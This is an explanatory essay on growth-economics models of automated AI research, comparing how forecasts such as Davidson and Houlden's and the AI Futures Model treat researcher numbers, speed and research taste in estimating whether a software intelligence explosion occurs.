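# Researcher quality, speed and numbers in models of automated research

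## How growth models count researchers

Economists attribute much of the long rise in living standards to the accumulation of ideas. Any number of people can use a better seed variety or chip design at once, so one discovery can raise everybody's income. Growth models express this as an equation in which the pace of technological progress depends on how much research is being done and how hard the next idea is to find. Economists wrote the equation with human researchers in mind, but people who forecast AI have since used it to work out what happens when AI systems do the research, including the research that produces better AI.

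That use requires a way to count AI researchers. If a company can run a million copies of an AI system that does a human scientist's job, the copies might be worth a million human scientists, or more, or fewer. They might be worth more if they think faster than people, choose better experiments, or pass on what they learn with less effort. They might be worth less if they all have the same ideas at the same time. Models differ in how they account for this, and the choice can determine whether a forecast shows progress speeding up or petering out.

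### The idea production function

Economists call the equation an idea production function. In the notation used from here on, it is

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the current level of technology. In studies of a whole economy, A usually means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. In studies of AI, it usually means the efficiency of the algorithms. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. R is research input, which in the simplest version is headcount, the number of researchers working at the same time. θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

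The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. With λ = 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much, for instance because some duplicate each other's work.

The difficulty parameter, β, is easiest to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives technology's growth rate as θ·R^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed group of researchers, this percentage rate stays constant if β is zero and falls over time if β is above zero. At β = 1, the group still adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and the rate falls only because A is getting bigger. The OECD uses corn yields to show that a constant yearly gain means a falling growth rate. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1.

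Many papers write φ in place of 1−β. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who wrote or co-wrote much of this literature, says he goes back and forth between the two. Jones (2022) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the φ version makes it easy to see whether past discoveries help today's researchers (φ above zero) or hinder them (φ below zero).

### From steady growth to ever more researchers

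The modern form of the equation goes back to Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which in effect sets λ = 1 and β = 0. A constant amount of research then produces constant percentage growth, and doubling the research permanently doubles the growth rate. Growth can continue without limit because the model makes new ideas proportional to old ones, so Romer called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He justified the assumption on the grounds that recent history, as of 1990, gave no evidence that opportunities for research were diminishing.

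Later users of the equation tend to forget that Romer defined research input as human capital, not as a headcount. Human capital was the education and training of the people doing research, measured by the years they had spent out of the labor market to get it. On this measure, a college-educated engineer today counts the same as one from a century ago. Today's engineer designs more only because there is a larger A to draw on. The measure therefore includes the researcher quality that comes with years of training, but leaves out differences between two engineers with the same degree.

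Jones objected in 1995 that if β were zero, productivity growth should have risen about fivefold since the early 1950s, because the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had grown more than fivefold. Productivity growth hadn't risen at all, so Jones let β be positive. Growth then stays constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which makes the long-run growth rate λ·n/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

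If the number of researchers, R, stops growing and β = 3, a technology growth rate of 1% falls to half that after about 33 years and to a quarter after a century. Growth stalls in the sense that technology still improves every year, but its growth rate heads toward zero. With β = 0.2, the first halving takes 500 years, which is too slow to notice in practice.

The number of people can't grow forever, and Jones argues that improving researchers mostly can't replace adding them as a source of lasting growth. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of education then makes a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The next generation starts from scratch and also gets twenty years, so it has no further gain. Better researchers therefore raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. In an older model,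 Robert Lucas avoids this limit by assuming that a person with twice the human capital also learns twice as much per hour, but Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

A one-time gain, such as the rise in education, can still be large. By Jones's rough accounting, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points of that, and population growth, the only permanent source of growth in the model, contributed 0.3.

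### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

The best-known attempt to measure β is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divided a technology's growth rate in each year by the research effort that went into it, and called the result research productivity. If β is zero, research productivity should stay flat. It fell in nearly every case they examined, which included the US economy as a whole, crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the accounts of individual firms.

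Bloom and colleagues' clearest example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a pattern known as Moore's law. They report that by the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These two facts give a rough estimate of β. Four decades at that pace is about 20 doublings of chip density, and an 18-fold increase is a little over 4 doublings of research effort. If λ = 1, β is the number of effort doublings divided by the number of density doublings, or about 0.2, which is also Jones's figure. Each doubling of density therefore raised the research effort needed for the next one by about 15%.

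For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives a β of about 3, which means that each doubling of productivity multiplies the research effort needed to keep growth constant by eight. For corn and soybeans, β is 6 or 7. The values for chips and soybeans differ by a factor of thirty, so the choice of industry matters when applying a value of β to AI.

When growth has been roughly constant, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio λ/β, the number of doublings of technology per doubling of research effort. The β values of 0.2 and 3 depend on the assumption that λ = 1. Someone who thinks researchers often duplicate each other's work, and so sets λ = 0.5, must halve both values to fit the same history.

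These studies measure research effort by spending rather than headcount. Bloom and colleagues divide total research spending by the wage of a skilled worker and call the result the effective number of researchers. If the skilled wage is $200,000, a laboratory that spends $100 million a year counts as 500 effective researchers, whether it employs 500 people at that wage or 250 at twice the wage. It still counts as 500 if half the money goes on microscopes, since research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, as the OECD points out.

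Researcher quality therefore enters the count only through pay. A scientist who earns twice as much as another and produces ten times as much counts as two researchers, and the rest of the difference appears as higher research productivity. Conversely, if an expanding field draws in people less suited to research, a possibility that Ekerdt and Wu (2026) build into a growth model, ideas could seem to be getting harder to find partly because the researchers are weaker.

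Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, some of the shortfall arises after the research is done, and the β of 3 for the whole economy overstates the difficulty of finding ideas. This seems a fair concern about productivity statistics, which reflect an idea only once firms are using it, but it applies less to transistor counts.

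Another group of economists kept β = 0 within each product line and argued that the number of product lines grows with the research workforce, so having more researchers overall does not necessarily mean having more per product. But chips and soybeans are about as close to single product lines as the data allow, and β was above zero for them too. The pattern to be explained has also become more pronounced, with productivity growth in US private business falling from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% in 2003–2022, according to later figures from Jones.

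### When technology produces the researchers

In the models so far, R is set outside the equation. It depends on how many children people have and how many of those children become scientists, and A does not affect it. This changes if AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computer chips. An algorithm that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many copies. R is then proportional to A, so better AI software increases the number of AI researchers, who improve the software further.

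Write R = c·A, where c is the number of copies the chips can run per unit of A, and put it into the equation for the growth rate:

growth rate = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

As technology improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Equivalently, progress accelerates when the ratio λ/β is above 1, and the loop stalls when it is below 1. Writers on AI call this ratio the returns to research, r, and it is the quantity that can be estimated from historical data.

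The two best-known estimates of r are about 5 for chips and about one third for the US economy, on either side of the line at r = 1. The table shows what each would imply for a self-feeding loop in which the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The values illustrate how the loop behaves and are not estimates for AI software.

| r | λ | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
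| 5 (as for chips) | 1 | 0.2 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 4.0 months | 2.3 months |
| 5 (as for chips) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 1/3 (as for the US economy) | 1 | 3 | 12 months | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |
| 1/3 (as for the US economy) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

In the top row, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before. These times sum to 28 months, at which point technology becomes infinite. The model must break down before then. Jones notes that if a best possible idea exists, progress continues until it reaches that idea. In the third row, each doubling cuts the growth rate to a quarter, and there seems to be little progress after the first few years. Comparing rows with the same r shows that, in this setting, the parallelization penalty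 changes how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to determine whether r is above 1 for AI software by comparing how fast software efficiency and the research effort behind it have grown. One estimate is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every 8 months. Another is that the cost of running such a model halves about every 4 months. Forethought uses the midpoint, 6 months, for both. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

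The weak point, it seems to me​an obvious one, is the research effort.

The comparison uses the number of human researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort, although those researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year. Some of the progress presumably came from the extra computing power, whereas in this loop the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought lists the fixed stock as one of the main obstacles to an acceleration, but thinks more efficient experiments could plausibly overcome it.

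The jump in research effort at the start of the loop is separate from the loop itself. According to Jones, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers. Adding a million AI researchers, spread evenly across all of science, would speed up progress by a little over a tenth if λ = 1. The effect would be far larger if they all worked on AI software, because few people work at the frontier of that field. Forethought expects automated researchers to outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after full automation. A hundredfold increase would make progress 100 times as fast if λ = 1, and 10 times as fast if λ = 0.5. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down from its new pace depends on r.

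Growth models can also handle research that is only partly automated. In Jones's version, with λ = 1, machines carry out a share s of research tasks, and the long-run growth rate is n/(β−s), where n is now population growth. If β = 2/3, technology grows 1.5 times as fast as the population with no automation, and 6 times as fast with half of the tasks automated. When two-thirds of the tasks are automated, the denominator reaches zero and growth explodes, even though humans still do a third of the tasks. Jones is wary of this result. Microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been automating parts of research for a century or more, and US growth has not risen, though it might have fallen without them.

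### Numbers, speed, quality and coordination

Each AI researcher counts as one more unit of R in these calculations, so in the plain equation a million AI researchers contribute exactly as much as a million human ones. But greater numbers are only the first of four ways AI research could outdo human research.

The second is serial speed, meaning how fast one researcher gets through steps that must be done in order. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person can finish ten weeks of reasoning in one week. Ten copies at human speed may take longer if step five needs the answer to step four. Entering the fast copy in the equation as ten ordinary ones would apply the penalty for crowding to a researcher working alone.

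Researcher quality is how much progress one researcher makes at a given speed and with given resources. Two scientists with the same laboratory and hours can differ in which experiments they think are worth running. The plain equation has no term for quality. θ could include it, but θ is a constant, and AI researchers would presumably get better as AI improves. If quality and speed rise with A, the exponent in the loop is larger than λ−β, and a loop that would stall if only the number of researchers grew might keep going.

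Coordination is how little a group loses when many of its members work on the same problem. Human scientists lose time when they duplicate experiments, sit in meetings and wait for each other's papers. In the equation, λ accounts for all of these losses, and any value of λ estimated from the history of research is a value for human researchers. Copies of one AI system might share results more completely than people do, but they might also make the same mistakes.

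Growth theorists had good reasons to leave most of this out. Romer distinguished a design, which anyone can copy for next to nothing, from a skill, which belongs to one person in one place. It costs as much to teach addition to a second person as to the first. Jones argued that quality can't sustain growth because people can spend only so many years in school. Neither reason applies well to AI. A trained model is a skill that can be copied like a design, though each copy needs chips to run on, and the next model doesn't have to start from scratch.

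Forecasts of AI still only partly distinguish the quality and speed of researchers from their number. Forethought describes its feedback loop as AI systems doing "better and/or faster" research, but it calibrates that loop using historical data that measure research effort by the number of people.

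## The view that better researchers are worth a number of extra researchers

The easiest way to include researcher quality in the growth equation is to convert it into headcount. Suppose a laboratory replaces all its scientists with slightly better ones, and its work speeds up as much as if it had doubled the number of original scientists. On this view, the change counts as a doubling of the workforce. The equation needs no new term, because R now covers both numbers and quality.

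In a Forethought report, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They distinguished efficiency improvements, which let a company do the same work with less computing power, from capability improvements, which let it do things that earlier systems did badly or not at all. They could quantify only the efficiency improvements. For example, nobody has a good measure of how much better ChatGPT was at conversation than its underlying model. But they suspected that capability improvements had mattered more, since most of AI's growing economic importance over the previous decade came from new abilities rather than from old ones getting cheaper.

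An estimate of r that covers only efficiency could therefore miss most progress. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to include capability in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by asking how many extra copies of an AI system each improvement was worth.

### How the model works

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI systems take over all the research on AI software at a leading company. They use "software" broadly, to cover algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and everything else that makes AI better apart from more computing power. From then on the company's computing power stays constant. Research input combines AI labor, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

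R = L^α·C^(1−α)

Their median value for α is 0.5, so doubling the labor alone raises research input by only 41%. L is again proportional to A, the level of software. Putting all this into the idea production function gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λα−β)

The exponent in the simple loop was λ−β. Here α shrinks λ, since thinking is only one part of research input and the other part is fixed. Davidson and Houlden then define p = λα and r = λα/β, and write the result as a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

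next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

As before, progress accelerates if r is above 1. The new parameter, p, is how many times the pace of progress doubles if the number of AI copies suddenly doubles. Their medians of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 give p = 0.3, so doubling the number of copies speeds up progress by 23%.

The definition of A accounts for researcher quality. A "doubling of software" is any improvement that speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies in parallel would. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI system is literally a doubling. A training method that leaves the number of copies unchanged also counts if it makes them better enough at research to speed up overall progress by 23%. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in thinking speed into doublings in the same way, although they treat speed separately when they estimate the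 initial jump from automating research.

How many extra copies an improvement in researcher quality is worth depends heavily on p. The lower p is, the less extra copies speed up research, and the more of them it takes to match the improvement. If better researchers double the pace of progress and p is 0.3, matching them would take ten times as many ordinary copies. Davidson and Houlden consider values of p from 0.15 to 0.6. Matching the same improvement would take about three times as many copies at 0.6 and about a hundred times as many at 0.15.

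In their simulations, however, Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently. They argue that the best evidence is about r itself, so a higher p should come with a higher β. This seems reasonable for historical data on efficiency but less so for capability, because a given gain in researcher quality should be worth fewer extra copies when p is high.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

Their estimate of r starts with image recognition, where they think the data are best. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, which makes r about 1.4 before any adjustments. Training efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

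A company whose training becomes twice as efficient can train the same model with half the computing power, or use all of its computing power to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the better model is worth two doublings of parallel copies, so they double r to 2.8.

Davidson and Houlden derive the factor of two in a footnote. The better model has twice the effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This doubles its useful output per unit of computing power N times. The efficiency gain also cuts the computing power needed to run that model by a factor of √2, which adds half a doubling, for a total of N + 0.5. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2.

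They then raise r from 2.8 to 4 because the image-recognition data leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. These include fine-tuning the model for particular tasks, writing better prompts, and giving it software that lets it use tools.

The remaining adjustments all lower r. Davidson and Houlden reduce it only from 4 to 3 to account for computing power for experiments no longer growing. They reason that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies have never been able to run an increasing number of them.

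Growing hardware has also given researchers fresh sets of easy discoveries, because some algorithms work only at large scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's measurements of image recognition, which hold the level of performance fixed. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch's 9 months, and multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

This reduction may be too small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from scaling up a few innovations that work better with more computing power. If so, past progress owed more to growing hardware than the OpenAI comparison suggests. But Epoch AI also considers some analyses of a software feedback loop too conservative.

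The last adjustment accounts for easy discoveries running out before full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero as it approaches them. Software might improve by three of those orders of magnitude by 2030, which would lower r from 1.7 to 1.2.

The table shows how much the result depends on the conversion of quality into extra researchers. The last two columns repeat the calculation with each of the values in the footnote, and change r by the same proportion at every later step.

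| After adjusting for | Davidson and Houlden (factor of 2) | Toy experiments only (1.7) | Human studies only (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (image-recognition data) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Improvements after training | 4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Easy discoveries running out by 2030 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

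With the toy experiments alone, the loop is right at the threshold between accelerating and stalling. Davidson and Houlden allow for this sort of uncertainty by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which gives about a 60% chance of acceleration.

They also estimate r without converting any capability gains. This estimate uses the growth of running efficiency, which can be slower than that of training efficiency. A model half the size takes half as much compute to run but only a quarter as much to train, because it also needs half as much data. They therefore lower the 1.4 to about 1. They then raise this to a range of 1 to 2 to account for techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, such as training a small model to imitate a large one.

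Davidson and Houlden describe this efficiency-only range as broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2, but it omits all three reductions that took r from 4 to 1.2. Fixed hardware and scarcer discoveries would slow efficiency research too, and the same proportional cut would lower the range to 0.3–0.6. A loop that produced only more copies would then stall, and the case for acceleration would depend on capability gains and how many extra copies they are worth.

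### What the model predicts

Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI copies replace each human researcher, and that each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, to estimate the initial jump from automating research. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as it has been recently, with a median of 8. Part of the evidence comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which five researchers from leading AI companies considered the same scenario. They guessed that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most thought that waiting for experiments to run would be the main constraint.

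The simulations measure progress in years at the recent overall rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that rate to software and half to growing computing power, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress at the recent software rate.

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

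Much of the projected progress comes from the initial jump in speed. An eightfold speed-up in software would deliver four years of overall progress in a year even if the pace then stayed constant. With every parameter at its median, the doubling rule gives about 26 doublings of software in the year, or a little over three years of overall progress. The first doubling takes about 11 days and the ninth just under 10. By then r has fallen below 1, because Davidson and Houlden lower it a little with every doubling, and progress begins to slow. Ten years of progress in one year generally requires r to start higher and the limits of software to be further away.

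Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They roughly illustrate six years of progress using estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts to 30 million. Each would think four times as fast as before, and the gap in ability between each of them and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. The model represents all of this with one number, A, which could have the same value for a company with far more AI researchers, none of them better than a top human expert.

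### Can a crowd equal a genius?

One reader of the analysis doubted that extra copies could substitute for better researchers at all. The reader thought that a few months into the feedback loop, the best AI researchers might be making advances each month that practically no number of people could make in that time. The reader imagined a clever person who had memorized and understood the entire internet. That person would approach research differently from anyone before, and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. If so, we could infer little about how quickly this person would run out of ideas from how quickly ordinary researchers do, and there are almost no data on researchers with such abilities.

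Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI rather than from more copies or faster thinking. He replied that ability can be converted into a number of researchers in small steps, without requiring a crowd to equal a genius. For example, one standard deviation of ability within the human range might speed up progress by a factor of 1.5, and tripling the number of researchers might do the same. He assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, and models each one as another tripling.

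After six steps, progress is about 11 times as fast, and the model represents this improvement as 729 times as many copies. Davidson accepts that 729 times as many real copies might not produce anything like that speedup. He thinks the model makes two unrealistic assumptions: that better researchers are equivalent to more researchers, and that adding researchers keeps helping at the same rate without limit. He hopes the two roughly cancel out.

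This defense has some merit. Engineers rate a car at 300 horsepower without supposing that 300 horses could pull it at motorway speed. Likewise, if quality keeps delivering a factor of 1.5 per step, the model gives the right pace even if the number of copies becomes absurd.

However, the two errors cancel only for the part of A that is quality. Some software improvements only produce more copies, and in Greenblatt's estimate the number of copies grows a thousandfold. Copies might increasingly get in each other's way as they multiply, so a constant p may overstate their contribution. The model can't correct for this, because A doesn't show how much of each doubling came from copies rather than quality.

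The other weak point is the assumption that the factor per step is constant. Davidson concedes that it might rise beyond the human range, because the most capable researcher in the world has no competition for the discoveries that only they can make. He suggests checking whether, among human researchers, the gain from extra ability grows as one approaches the best in a field. He guesses that it does, which would mean that the model gives quality too little weight.

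### Four times or 2.2 times

Davidson also checked his conversion against a separate estimate, which this time suggested that he had overrated quality. With his median parameters, each doubling of effective compute is worth two doublings of copies and p is 0.3, so ten times as much effective compute makes research progress 10^(2 × 0.3), or about 4, times as fast.

For the check, he used a survey of AI researchers by the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The survey implied that a laboratory made up entirely of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one of only median researchers. He combined this with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to get from the weaker kind of expert to the stronger, and calculated that ten times as much effective compute speeds up research by a factor of 2.2. He had first got 1.5 because he compared the top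 researchers with a company's actual staff, but he corrected it after another reader spotted the mistake.

The paper's footnotes allow a rough reconstruction. Davidson and Houlden take the median expert at a leading company to be about the thousandth best in the world. Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute moves an AI system up the ranking by a factor of 100 million. At that rate, a thousandfold rise in rank takes about 2.25 tenfold increases in effective compute. Spreading a 6.25-fold speed-up evenly over them gives a speed-up of about 2.2 or 2.3 times for each tenfold increase.

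The difference between 4 and 2.2 compounds with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Over a millionfold increase, research would speed up by a factor of about 4,000 with the higher figure and a little over 100 with the lower one, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

It also affects r. With p at 0.3, a speed-up of 2.2 means that each doubling of effective compute is worth about 1.1 doublings of copies. If we replace the factor of 2 in the estimate of r with 1.1 and keep the later adjustments in proportion, r falls from 1.2 to about 0.7. Perhaps we should also add half a doubling for the lower cost of running the model, as the footnote does, which would raise r to just under 1. Neither value would produce an acceleration.

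The figure of 2.2 may be too low. Greenblatt assumed that some of the extra effective compute would go into more copies and faster thinking, so a company that put all of it into quality should gain more. Davidson also objected that his check seemed to make doubling effective compute less useful than doubling the number of copies. With p at 0.3, that was true of his original figure of 1.5 but isn't true of 2.2. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to quality, and that the question remained a big source of uncertainty in the model. This seems right, since the survey asked people to guess how a company of top researchers would perform, and nobody has run such a company.

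### Changes in 2026

Davidson and Eth returned to the conversion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which they wrote with Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). The paper's supplement treats it more cautiously. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a measure of software should weigh efficiency against capability, or how to convert gains in training efficiency into a number of researchers. Their calculation assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. A doubling of training efficiency therefore counts as one doubling of researchers, whereas Davidson and Houlden had counted two.

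Their forecast is nevertheless more dramatic, mainly because they set aside the limits on computing power for experiments. They take r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates it for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. At the central values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first.

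The average value of λ behind this forecast is 1.4, which is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would get more done when there are more of them. More likely, the estimate credits researchers with the results of growing computing power, which Chan and colleagues warn would bias r upward. They also mention a downward bias, which matches the reader's objection to Davidson. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, better AI adds more to research than their proportional rule allows.

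Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, prefers the name "labour explosion" for what many of these models describe, because when A stands for efficiency, the loop produces ever more AI labor but the AI never becomes more intelligent. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to make themselves smarter. Davidson and Houlden do include smarter AI in A, but they still count it as extra labor.

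*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the efficiency of algorithms and the capability of AI systems as separate quantities, without converting capability into a number of extra researchers. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. If *a* is the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by 1%, and *b* is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency improves by 1%, progress accelerates when *a*·*b* is larger than β. A company could in principle measure *a* by observing how much faster its research goes with a better model, without estimating how many copies the improvement was worth.

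Cunningham and colleagues make a tentative estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without growth in other inputs. Based on how much AI engineers say the tools speed them up, the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Those reports come from people working with AI, so they may be a poor guide to research done entirely by AI systems.

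## The view that research judgment matters most

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. More programmers, or more AI copies that write code, would let it prepare each experiment sooner. But once the chips are always busy, extra programmers only lengthen the queue. The company can still make faster progress by choosing better experiments or learning more from each one. The skill of doing this is called research taste, which also includes judging which direction a whole research program should take.

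The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, thinks that if AI research ever speeds up very sharply, better research taste will probably be the main cause. It also thinks that measuring improvements in AI by the quality of research taste is more natural than converting everything into a number of parallel workers, as Davidson and Houlden do.

### Room above the best human

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked the more general question of how large the return is when a mind uses its abilities to improve those same abilities. He used a nuclear reactor as an illustration. Each neutron leads to k new neutrons on average, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons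 arrived late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that improves its own software is closer to the case without delay, since it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory.

The argument for a k below 1 is that most problems involve searching a vast number of possibilities, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed gain. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908, then reinvesting that gain raises it only to 6.915, and progress practically stops. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish little more than one. An intermediate view puts k just above 1, because the world economy has long grown at a roughly steady rate and a single AI system would add little to it.

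Yudkowsky argued for a k well above 1 on the grounds that people have never been able to invest the profits of their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, so the steady growth of human economies may be a poor guide to what AI could do. He added that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before, though he called this comparison incredibly oversimplified. Chess provides evidence for both sides. Programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, but by 2013 the software had been improving much faster than the hardware. A program that can identify which moves to ignore needs to search far less.

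Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, applies similar reasoning to research taste. He argues that the best researchers in a field are perhaps ten times as good as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains, genes and experience are nearly the same. If small differences between brains affect taste this much, human taste is probably far below the limit. A population trillions of times larger would contain people far better than today's best, and an AI system could differ from a human brain by a factor of a thousand in size or experience.

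Researchers with better taste need fewer experiments for a given advance. In the extreme, a researcher could work out the next design from experiments others had already run. If an AI system can double its taste, and the second doubling takes less time than the first, the improvement becomes self-reinforcing. Kokotajlo calls this a "Tastularity". He adds that even if it doesn't happen, gains in taste, speed, coding and the number of copies might together be enough.

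This is a good argument that taste has a lot of room to improve, but it gives little indication of how fast AI would improve it. A tenfold gain in taste would not be an explosion if it took a century of research. The pace depends on how much each software improvement increases taste, and on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have tried to estimate both.

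### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Their first attempt was the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, which had superhuman coders arriving in 2027 and general superintelligence in 2028. It divided the route to superintelligence into milestones. A superhuman coder would match the output a company's programming staff would have if every programmer were as good as the best of them, had 30 copies and worked 30 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher would also match the best human's research taste, and a superintelligent one would far exceed it.

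For each step, the forecasters estimated how many years human researchers would need on their own, then divided that by how much AI would speed up the work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a rough example from memory in AXRP's podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), in which three years of human research takes three-fifths of a year at five times the speed. The division works because the humans and the AI start from the same technology and so face equally hard problems. Lifland considers the human-only years the weakest part of the method, since it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. With the forecast's median values and no growth in computing power, each doubling of the pace of research took about 70% as long as the one before.

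In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which needs no human-only years. It has coding and taste as separate skills, and computing power can grow. Its central equation is

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and on computing power for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. Adding coders brings diminishing returns, with λ at about 0.5. Even unlimited coding labor would speed up research only to a ceiling, which Lifland recalls as about 15 times the human pace. The group's 90% range runs from 2 to about 200 times. Taste multiplies throughput, so doubling taste doubles research effort even when every chip is in use.

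The group measures taste by the value gained per experiment, so twice the taste produces twice the progress from the same experiments by definition. But its claims about how much taste varies and how quickly AI acquires it are empirical.

*Pseudocode for the model*, an unsigned note on an earlier simulation apparently by the same group, describes the skill more concretely. In the simulation, a team with a taste of 10 draws ten experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the best one. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in value, the best of ten is typically worth about 5 times as much as the median experiment and the best of 100 about 15 times as much, so considering ten times as many ideas only triples the result. A crowd of average researchers who tried to make up for poor judgment by suggesting more experiments would face the same diminishing returns, and somebody would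 still have to recognize the best suggestion without running them all.

The AI Futures Model assumes that taste among human researchers follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the top researcher (about one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median) has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, which is also the figure Davidson used to illustrate his conversion.

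The ratio of 3.7 rests largely on a survey with 12 respondents and is much smaller than the differences in Kokotajlo's argument. Between the 90th percentile and the top, the curve gives a factor of about 2.2, whereas Kokotajlo had suggested ten.

AI systems move along the same scale, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of standard deviations. The group estimated that number from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills.

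### When taste alone is enough

Suppose AI now does all the research, while computing power and coding labor stay constant. Effective compute then rises only with A, the efficiency of the software. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, so that taste is proportional to A^m. Research effort is taste multiplied by a constant, and the idea production function gives

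growth rate = constant × A^(m−β)

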